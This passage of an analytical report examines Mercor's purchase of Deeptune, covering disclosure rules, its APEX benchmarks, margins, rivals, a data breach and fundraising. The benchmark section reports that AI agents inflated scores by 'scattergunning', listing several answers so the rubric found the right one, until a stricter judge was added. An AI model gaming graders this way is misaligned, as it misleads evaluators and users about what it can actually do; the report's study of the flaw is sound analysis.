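The model investors' rights agreement requires the consent of the investor-appointed directors for any transaction between the company and its directors, officers or employees. If Mercor bought Deeptune shares directly from Foody, it would probably have needed that consent. If Deeptune merged with a Mercor subsidiary, Foody could argue that the transaction was with Deeptune rather than with him, although he would still have received part of the price.

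The same list restricts the company from owning shares in another business unless it owns all of them. Under that wording, Mercor would have needed approval from the investors' directors to take a small stake in Deeptune in March, but that clause would not have required their approval to buy the whole company in July. This may be an innocent reason for Foody to have used his own money, since a personal cheque was quicker. It would also mean that the investors' directors had no say in the March investment.

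A share sale gives new investors another chance to ask about conflicts of interest. In the model share purchase agreement, the company states that it has no undisclosed deals with its officers, and that its officers own no part of businesses it deals with, apart from small holdings in listed companies. The company lists any exceptions in a separate schedule. According to Forge, Mercor sold shares at the $20 billion valuation in August, about a month after the Deeptune announcement. If Mercor used these terms, its lawyers would have had to consider whether to list Foody's part in the purchase. The buyers of those shares may know more than The Next Web could find out, but they would have learned it after Mercor had committed to the deal.

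Audited accounts are another possible source. American accounting rules require both private and listed companies to disclose material related-party transactions, and large investors usually receive the accounts each year. An auditor might still decide that a stake worth a few hundred thousand dollars was too small to mention.

Smaller shareholders, including former employees, have fewer rights. Delaware lets a shareholder with a proper purpose inspect certain company records, including board minutes and the papers directors received before a decision. The Next Web's question could probably be answered from those documents. But many startups ask employees to waive this right when they receive their shares, and a shareholder who sees the records might have to keep them confidential.

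### What a stock market listing would make public

Forge reported that Mercor had not filed for a stock market listing as of 20 August 2026. If it files, it will have to publish a prospectus with a section on related-party transactions. The SEC's long-standing rule covers deals of more than $120,000 in which a director, executive officer or large shareholder has a material interest. The company must name the person, explain the interest, and give the approximate value of the deal and of the person's share of it.

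A prospectus covers the three most recent full financial years and the current year to date. If Mercor's financial year is the calendar year, any prospectus it files by the end of 2029 would cover July 2026. It could therefore show what Mercor paid for Deeptune and how much of that went to Foody.

Under an important exception, owning less than 10% of a company on the other side of a deal does not by itself give an insider an indirect material interest. Foody's shares therefore probably would not require Mercor to report its earlier orders from Deeptune. It is less clear that the exception would cover the purchase itself, because Foody would have received money for his shares, which looks like a direct interest. A cautious company would disclose the purchase, especially after press coverage, but one with a very small payment to report could argue that the payment was immaterial.

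The SEC also requires companies to describe how they review related-party transactions, and to identify any reported deal that their policy did not cover or where they did not follow it. This disclosure comes closest to answering The Next Web's question. But companies often adopt such a policy only when they are about to list, and a prospectus may say only that earlier transactions predate the policy.

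After listing, Mercor would also have to follow stock exchange rules. Nasdaq, for example, requires the audit committee or another independent group of directors to review related-party transactions. A future purchase from Foody would then need this kind of review. Nobody outside Mercor can confirm that the Deeptune acquisition had one.

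## How the purchase fits Mercor's strategy, 2025 to November 2026

In 2025 Mercor grew mainly by supplying more experts to AI laboratories. Its run rate rose from $100 million in March to more than $450 million in September, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Customers leaving Scale AI probably contributed to this growth. But selling expert time limits Mercor's profit, because it has to pay a contractor for every extra hour it sells. The owner of simulated software pays to build it once and can then use it for thousands of tasks.

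Mercor was moving towards reusable products before it bought Deeptune. In October 2025 it published its first benchmark, APEX. In January 2026 it added APEX-Agents, along with Archipelago, a free program that runs agents in simulated workplaces and grades their work. A month later it bought a company that built training environments.

### The purchase of Sepal AI

Deeptune was at least Mercor's second acquisition, although some reports described it as the first. Orrick, the law firm that advised Mercor, announced the earlier purchase of Sepal AI on 6 February 2026 in *Mercor Acquires Sepal AI* (2026). Sepal made training data, benchmarks and reinforcement learning environments for AI laboratories. Mercor said Sepal's team would help train models on the most complex tasks people perform.

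Contrary Research suggests that Mercor was also buying Sepal's relationships with researchers at the laboratories. It describes Sepal as a specialist in environments and hard-to-organise expert projects. Deeptune specialised in the imitation software itself, so the two companies' work partly overlapped.

Mercor had owned a team of environment builders for five months when Foody called Deeptune's platform "the missing piece". He also told Lazarus that Mercor was already the market leader in building environments. If so, Deeptune mainly added capacity to an existing business rather than filling a gap.

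### What the APEX benchmarks measure

The first version of APEX, the written test in banking, consulting, law and medicine, had 200 cases. Each would take a professional one to eight hours, and the average case had 29 grading criteria. OpenAI's GPT-5 came first among 21 models.

APEX-Agents leaves out medicine and tests longer work in several programs. Its 480 original tasks take place in 33 simulated projects, which Mercor calls worlds. Before building them, Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers about how they spent their time at work. The task writers came from firms such as Goldman Sachs, McKinsey and Latham & Watkins, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*.

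Mercor reports the results in two ways. The mean score is the average share of criteria that an agent meets. Pass@1 is the share of tasks on which it meets every criterion on the first attempt. An agent that met nine out of ten criteria on every task would have a mean score of 90% and a Pass@1 of zero. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports that a model trained on nearly 2,000 of Mercor's tasks had a mean score of 54.8% in corporate law but a Pass@1 of 26.6%.

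The table compares early leading scores with those in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* in late November 2026.

| Benchmark | Work tested | Early leading score | Leading score, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-1 | Written answers in four professions | 64.2% (GPT-5) | 81.1% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| APEX-Agents | Long tasks in banking, consulting and law | 24% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 84.2% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
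| APEX-SWE | Software engineering | 41.5% (GPT-5.3 Codex) | 67.6% (Opus 5.5) |
| APEX-Accounting | Accounting software, spreadsheets and PDFs | Not available | 71.5% (Gemini 4 Argon) |

Models have clearly improved, but the rise on APEX-Agents from 24% to 84.2% probably exaggerates how much. In September 2026 Mercor replaced the benchmark with a version that had 240 clearer tasks, which raised scores overall. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 then led with a Pass@1 of 68.6%. The early 24% was also a Pass@1, but Mercor has ranked agents by both Pass@1 and mean score. If the November figure of 84.2% is a mean score, it overstates how often the agent finishes a whole task.

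The September revision also closed a loophole. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents had been raising their scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one. A banker valuing a company would choose either the mean or the median of comparable companies, but an agent could report both and pass, because the rubric checked only whether the right figure appeared. Mercor called this "scattergunning" and introduced a judge that gives such answers zero. The new judge also wrongly fails criteria more often, at a rate of 8.0%, up from 5.3%.

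Mercor sells rubrics for training as well as testing. If the training rubrics had the same loophole, a lab using them would have rewarded its agent for hedging. Mercor found the problem about six months after releasing APEX-Agents, even though professionals had written and reviewed the tasks.

The revised benchmark also measures consistency, which helps a company decide whether an agent can work unsupervised. Pass^4 is the share of tasks that an agent completes on all four attempts. An agent with a 70% chance of completing each task would complete only 24% of tasks four times in a row if its attempts were independent. Actual scores can be higher because agents tend to succeed repeatedly on some tasks and fail repeatedly on others. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best score in September, at 56.3%.

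### Mercor as both trainer and examiner

The benchmarks also serve as advertising for Mercor's training data. Contrary Research describes a "flywheel" in which APEX shows what models cannot do, and laboratories then pay Mercor's experts for training data to correct those weaknesses. Mercor also licenses more than 50,000 ready-made tasks written by the same expert network.

This gives Mercor a reason to look for weaknesses that it can sell a fix for. It also makes high scores harder to interpret, because a laboratory can buy training tasks that closely resemble the test. The gains from such training can be large. In a June post, Mercor (2026) reported that Trajectory Labs had used APEX-Agents to train GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, and raised its pass rate from 5% to 25%.

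Mercor is inconsistent about how much of the benchmark is public. It describes the entire APEX-Agents dataset as open, but says on the same page that it keeps the full task set private so that models cannot train on it. Publishing the tasks lets outsiders check Mercor's work, but also lets laboratories train models on them.

The scores still have some value. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete for the top places, and a flawed test would annoy at least some of Mercor's customers. Bennett and colleagues also published their tasks and the program that runs the agents. But with Deeptune, Mercor can supply the practice software and tasks as well as the final test, so a careful customer would want a second test from someone else.

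### The case for owning the software

Foody argued that customers could now buy a complete environment from one company, and he promised laboratories faster delivery and better training.

Combining the experts' work with Deeptune's should make coordination easier. Suppose a lawyer writes a task in which an agent must get a contract approved. The imitation software needs a working approval button, and the verifier must be able to check whether the right person pressed it. If two companies divide this work, every change has to pass between them. The faulty verifier in the Echoverse messaging application is an example of what can happen when the software and the verifier stop matching.

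Mercor had run into a related problem in its own benchmark. Bennett and colleagues searched 26,302 attempts for the programming packages that agents tried to use, and installed every package that came up at least 25 times. Without those packages, an agent might fail a banking task only because software was missing, but appear to know too little about finance.

Ownership could also raise Mercor's profit margin by letting it sell the same task to several customers. Suppose Mercor pays experts $1,300 to write a task. If it sells the task once for $2,000, it keeps 35% of the revenue. It keeps 46% if it sells the task to two customers for $1,200 each, and 57% if it sells to three for $1,000 each.

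These prices are invented, but Mercor has forecast margins of about that size. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor expects 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Mercor attributed the expected increase to its growing size and a changing mix of business.

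Laboratories may refuse to share tasks, because a competitor could train on the same ones, but software is easier to reuse. Mercor could put two laboratories' private tasks into separate copies of the same imitation Salesforce without either laboratory learning what the other was training its model to do. This reusable software is a better reason to buy Deeptune than its revenue, which was tiny compared with Mercor's.

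### Staying a customer or building the software in-house

Mercor could have kept buying from Deeptune without acquiring it. It would have avoided the purchase price and could have switched suppliers if Deeptune's quality fell, or stopped buying if AI agents learned to build equally good copies for much less.

But Deeptune had only about 20 employees and also sold to AI laboratories, so Mercor would have had to compete with them for its time. A rival could have bought Deeptune, or Deeptune might have used its new funding to hire its own experts. Mercor could have reduced these risks with a long contract that reserved part of Deeptune's capacity, although that would not have stopped a rival from buying the company.

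Mercor could also realistically have built the software in-house, since it had Archipelago, Sepal's team and plenty of money. If Mercor paid a net $160 million for Deeptune, as in the earlier example, the same amount would have paid 20 engineers Deeptune's advertised salaries for more than 30 years.

That comparison leaves out the value of time. A new team would have had to find good engineers and repeat Deeptune's mistakes while laboratories were already placing orders. At a run rate of $2 billion, raising Mercor's margin by two percentage points would bring in $40 million a year and cover $160 million in four years. A fairly small improvement could therefore pay for the acquisition, if Deeptune's staff stayed and Mercor kept growing.

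The argument for buying Deeptune is strongest if a shortage of environments was limiting Mercor's sales in mid-2026. Foody said that environments had become the main constraint on reinforcement learning, but he was announcing an acquisition and had an interest in saying so. Mercor has not reported how many orders it turned away or how long customers waited.

### Competitors that also sell complete environments

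Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing also combine experts with simulated software. Deeptune therefore did not give Mercor a product that nobody else had.

Surge may be Mercor's most serious rival. Contrary Research reports that Surge had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024 and had grown without outside investors. Its Corecraft environment already combined a simulated retailer with expert rubrics. By July 2026 Surge was reportedly raising money at a valuation near $25 billion, according to The Next Web.

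Scale AI has tried to make its data believable by starting with a real company. One environment in its *RL Environments* uses anonymised records from 2023 to 2026 from a mobile game studio with 51 employees. An agent has to work across ten systems, and the longest tasks need more than 500 tool calls. Other environments imitate an accounting firm, a mortgage broker and a logistics company. After training the open model Qwen3.8-27B on them, Scale reported gains of 13 percentage points on one outside benchmark and three on another.

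Scale has a commercial interest in these results, and the second gain is small. But neither Mercor nor Deeptune appears to have published a similar before-and-after test of Deeptune's environments. Scale's main disadvantage is Meta's 49% stake, which still gives OpenAI and Google a reason not to share their training plans with Scale.

Scale sued Mercor in September 2025, alleging that a former employee had taken confidential documents about its customers before joining Mercor. The two companies were competing for valuable accounts, and losing OpenAI and Google had already damaged Scale.

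Turing started by matching companies with software developers and later expanded into environments for coding and other work. It had a run rate of about $300 million in early 2025. Turing's pool has more than three million developers, according to Contrary Research, so it has less need than Mercor to buy engineering talent. Mercor's larger advantage is probably in work that requires bankers, doctors or lawyers.

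### Dependence on a few laboratories

Mercor's largest customers could also become competitors. Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% of it came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. The top customers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two newer laboratories, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab.

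That left about $55 million from everyone else. If one of the largest laboratories had cut its orders sharply, ordinary companies could not have made up the difference in 2026.

Buying Deeptune may not reduce this risk much, because AI laboratories employ thousands of good programmers and have coding agents that can build imitations of software. Recruiting and managing thousands of lawyers is further from their usual work. With Deeptune, Mercor expanded into the part of an environment that its biggest customers could most easily build themselves.

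The purchase makes more sense for customers outside AI. A bank or insurer might have nobody who has built a training environment, so it would have more reason to pay one supplier for the software, the experts and the test. Mercor's forecasts depend heavily on such customers. It expects AI startups and large companies to bring in more revenue than foundation-model makers by 2028, and the model makers' share to fall below one-third by 2030.

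If the laboratories kept spending at their pace in the first half of 2026, about $1.1 billion a year, other customers would have to spend more than $2.2 billion a year for the laboratories' share to fall below one-third. That is about 20 times those customers' annualized spending in the first half. The share could also fall if the laboratories bought less, but investors would not welcome that kind of diversification.

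### What the $2 billion run rate means

A run rate of $2 billion in June 2026 means that Mercor billed about $167 million that month. The other $447 million of the half-year total came from the previous five months, an average of about $89 million a month, so June's billings were almost twice the earlier average.

Rapid growth could explain this. Foody told Lazarus that the run rate had doubled in four months, and 茄子 reported that Mercor expected $2.8 billion by the end of the year. But laboratories buy tasks in large batches, so one month can also be unusually busy. Doubling the first half's revenue gives $1.23 billion, a safer measure of what Mercor had been selling.

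Mercor pays 60 to 70% of its billings to contractors, so it keeps $600 million to $800 million of the $2 billion. At the second quarter's 33% margin, it would keep about $660 million.

In 2025, TechCrunch's *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate* reported two arguments for counting the full amount as revenue: that audit firms recommend it, and that Surge and Scale do the same. Gross revenue is therefore useful for comparing these three companies, but comparing it with an ordinary software company's revenue would make Mercor look stronger than it is.

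A valuation of $20 billion is ten times Mercor's gross run rate. It is 25 times net revenue of $800 million, or about 33 times net revenue of $600 million. If the whole first half is a better guide than June, Mercor would keep roughly $370 million to $490 million a year, and the valuation would be 41 to 54 times net revenue.

Still, investors were paying less for each dollar of revenue than in October 2025, because Mercor's valuation had doubled by July 2026 while its gross run rate had more than quadrupled. In October 2025, Mercor was valued at $10 billion and had a gross run rate of about $450 million. At the 2025 margin of 27%, it was keeping about $120 million a year, so the valuation was more than 80 times net revenue.

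Net revenue also includes money that Mercor has to spend on its own employees and the AI models it uses. In November, Foody wrote that Mercor spent three times as much on running models as on employees' salaries. Its last known profit was $6 million, for the first half of 2025.

### The data breach and Meta's pause

In March 2026 hackers tampered with LiteLLM, a free programming library that many companies use to build AI tools, and used it to copy an estimated four terabytes of Mercor's data. This is a supply-chain attack, in which intruders go through a component that companies rely on instead of breaking into each company directly.

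A class action filed in April alleged that the stolen material included passport scans, tax and bank details, interview recordings, and facial biometrics. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed responsibility and offered data for sale. Mercor said in June that the breach had affected only a very limited subset of sensitive information, and that it had no evidence of fraud.

Meta, then a large customer, paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely. In July Foody told Lazarus that "every frontier lab has expanded their relationship with us" since the breach. That claim is hard to reconcile with Meta's pause if Meta counts as a frontier lab, and Mercor counted it as one when describing its customers in 2025. Foody also told Lazarus that Mercor's customers included every "Magnificent Seven" technology company except Tesla, and Meta is one of the seven.

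His claim was too broad, though he may have been thinking only of the laboratories that stayed. On 22 July, almost two weeks after the interview, 茄子 wrote that Meta had still not resumed work. OpenAI and Anthropic continued, and Mercor could not easily have doubled its run rate if its main customers had been leaving.

No one has publicly reported Meta's return since then. Mercor's November benchmark results include Meta's Muse models, but Mercor can test a model without selling anything to its maker. The July investor documents did not list Meta among the top customers, and Foody did not mention Meta in his November announcement.

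The breach also complicates the argument for buying everything from one supplier. A laboratory can simplify its purchasing by getting its experts, tasks, software and tests from Mercor, but it then reveals more of its training plans to a single company, and a successful attack on Mercor could expose more.

### The $750 million round

On 10 July, Nieva (2026) reported in *Empresa de etiquetado de datos con IA, Mercor, busca recaudar 500 mdd* that Mercor wanted to raise $500 million at a $20 billion valuation and expected to finish that month. On 10 November, Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at the same valuation. Forge's records of share sales in August suggest that at least part of the money had arrived months before the announcement.

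The round included an employee tender, in which employees sell some of their shares to investors and keep the proceeds. Riley (2026) noted in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that Mercor had not disclosed how much of the money went to employees and how much to the company. If the company still raised the $500 million it had sought in July, employees received the other $250 million, but this is only a guess.

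Mercor named no lead investor. The participants included Benchmark, Felicis and General Catalyst, which had invested before, as well as Nvidia, Salesforce, Zoom and funds managed by affiliates of Apollo. Nvidia is one of the Magnificent Seven companies, so by Foody's description it was already a Mercor customer when it invested.

Deeptune builds imitations of Salesforce's software, and Salesforce's investment could make cooperation easier. Salesforce could provide technical details that improve the imitations, or let Mercor train agents in the real software. Neither company has announced such an arrangement, and Salesforce may simply have wanted a stake in a fast-growing supplier.

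### Selling to ordinary companies

In the November announcement, Foody set out a plan to sell to companies throughout the economy. These companies would start with an open model, which its maker lets others download and modify, and train it further for their own work. This would cost far less than building a leading model from scratch.

Mercor would first write a test based on the customer's actual work. If an insurer wanted an agent to handle claims, for example, insurance experts could explain how to assess damage, but only the insurer's staff would know when its rules require a manager's approval. Mercor would turn both kinds of knowledge into tasks and criteria, test several models, and then train one where it performed badly.

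That agent could practise in Deeptune's software. But an insurer's version of Salesforce may have its own screens, fields and approval rules, which a general copy would omit. Earlier experiments that tested agents on real websites suggest that training helps more when the copy closely matches the software an agent will use.

Copying each customer's system would make the environment more useful but harder to sell to others, which could hold down the margins that Mercor expects to grow. Mercor might solve this by building a general Salesforce copy and adding each customer's changes, so it repeats only part of the work. Whether Deeptune makes this business profitable could depend on how much work Mercor would have to repeat.

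Mercor has some customers outside the AI laboratories. Its fundraising documents listed the bank Citi, the investment firm Blue Owl and the financial software company Ramp, which also worked with Mercor on APEX-Accounting. Jai Das of Sapphire Ventures, which invested in the November round, told Riley that he expects demand from ordinary companies to grow as open models improve. Mercor has not published results from a company that uses an agent trained this way.

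### Sales to Chinese laboratories

Mercor also plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and is seeking more business from Chinese model developers, according to Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Forbes estimates that the six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies, as reported in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

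That business could bring Mercor into conflict with its American customers. In early December the founders of Micro1 and Scale criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese companies, Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Mercor's chief executive replied that Chinese customers provided less than 1% of revenue, and denied that the company had helped them copy models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

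Both critics founded competing businesses, so they had a reason to make Mercor look unreliable. One percent of a $2 billion run rate is $20 million a year. Losing OpenAI or Anthropic over those sales would almost certainly cost Mercor far more than the sales brought in.

### Jason Wei and Deeptune's work since July

On 18 November Foody announced that Jason Wei was leaving Meta's Superintelligence Labs to join Mercor, where Wei became chief scientist. 机器之心's *思维链之父Jason Wei离开Meta，加盟200亿美元AI独角兽* (2026) calls Wei the "father of chain of thought", a method in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Wei's appointment supports Mercor's claim that it wants to do research on training as well as recruit experts. The appointment came too late to influence the Deeptune purchase or the September benchmark revision.

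Mercor has released very little about what Deeptune's team has done since July. The best evidence that Mercor is using what it bought is Riley's statement in November that part of Mercor's training for companies runs on Deeptune's software. Riley did not name a customer or describe an environment, and Foody's announcement said only that practice in realistic environments was the reason for the purchase.

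Foody also repeated his July claim about hundreds of recreated applications, but that work predated the acquisition. After Deeptune joined, Bennett and colleagues improved the software used in APEX-Agents, but they thanked Mercor's experts and did not mention Deeptune.

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence of a new product, benchmark or training result from the Deeptune team at Mercor. Five months is a short time, and the team may have worked on undisclosed projects, since laboratories usually keep suppliers' work confidential.
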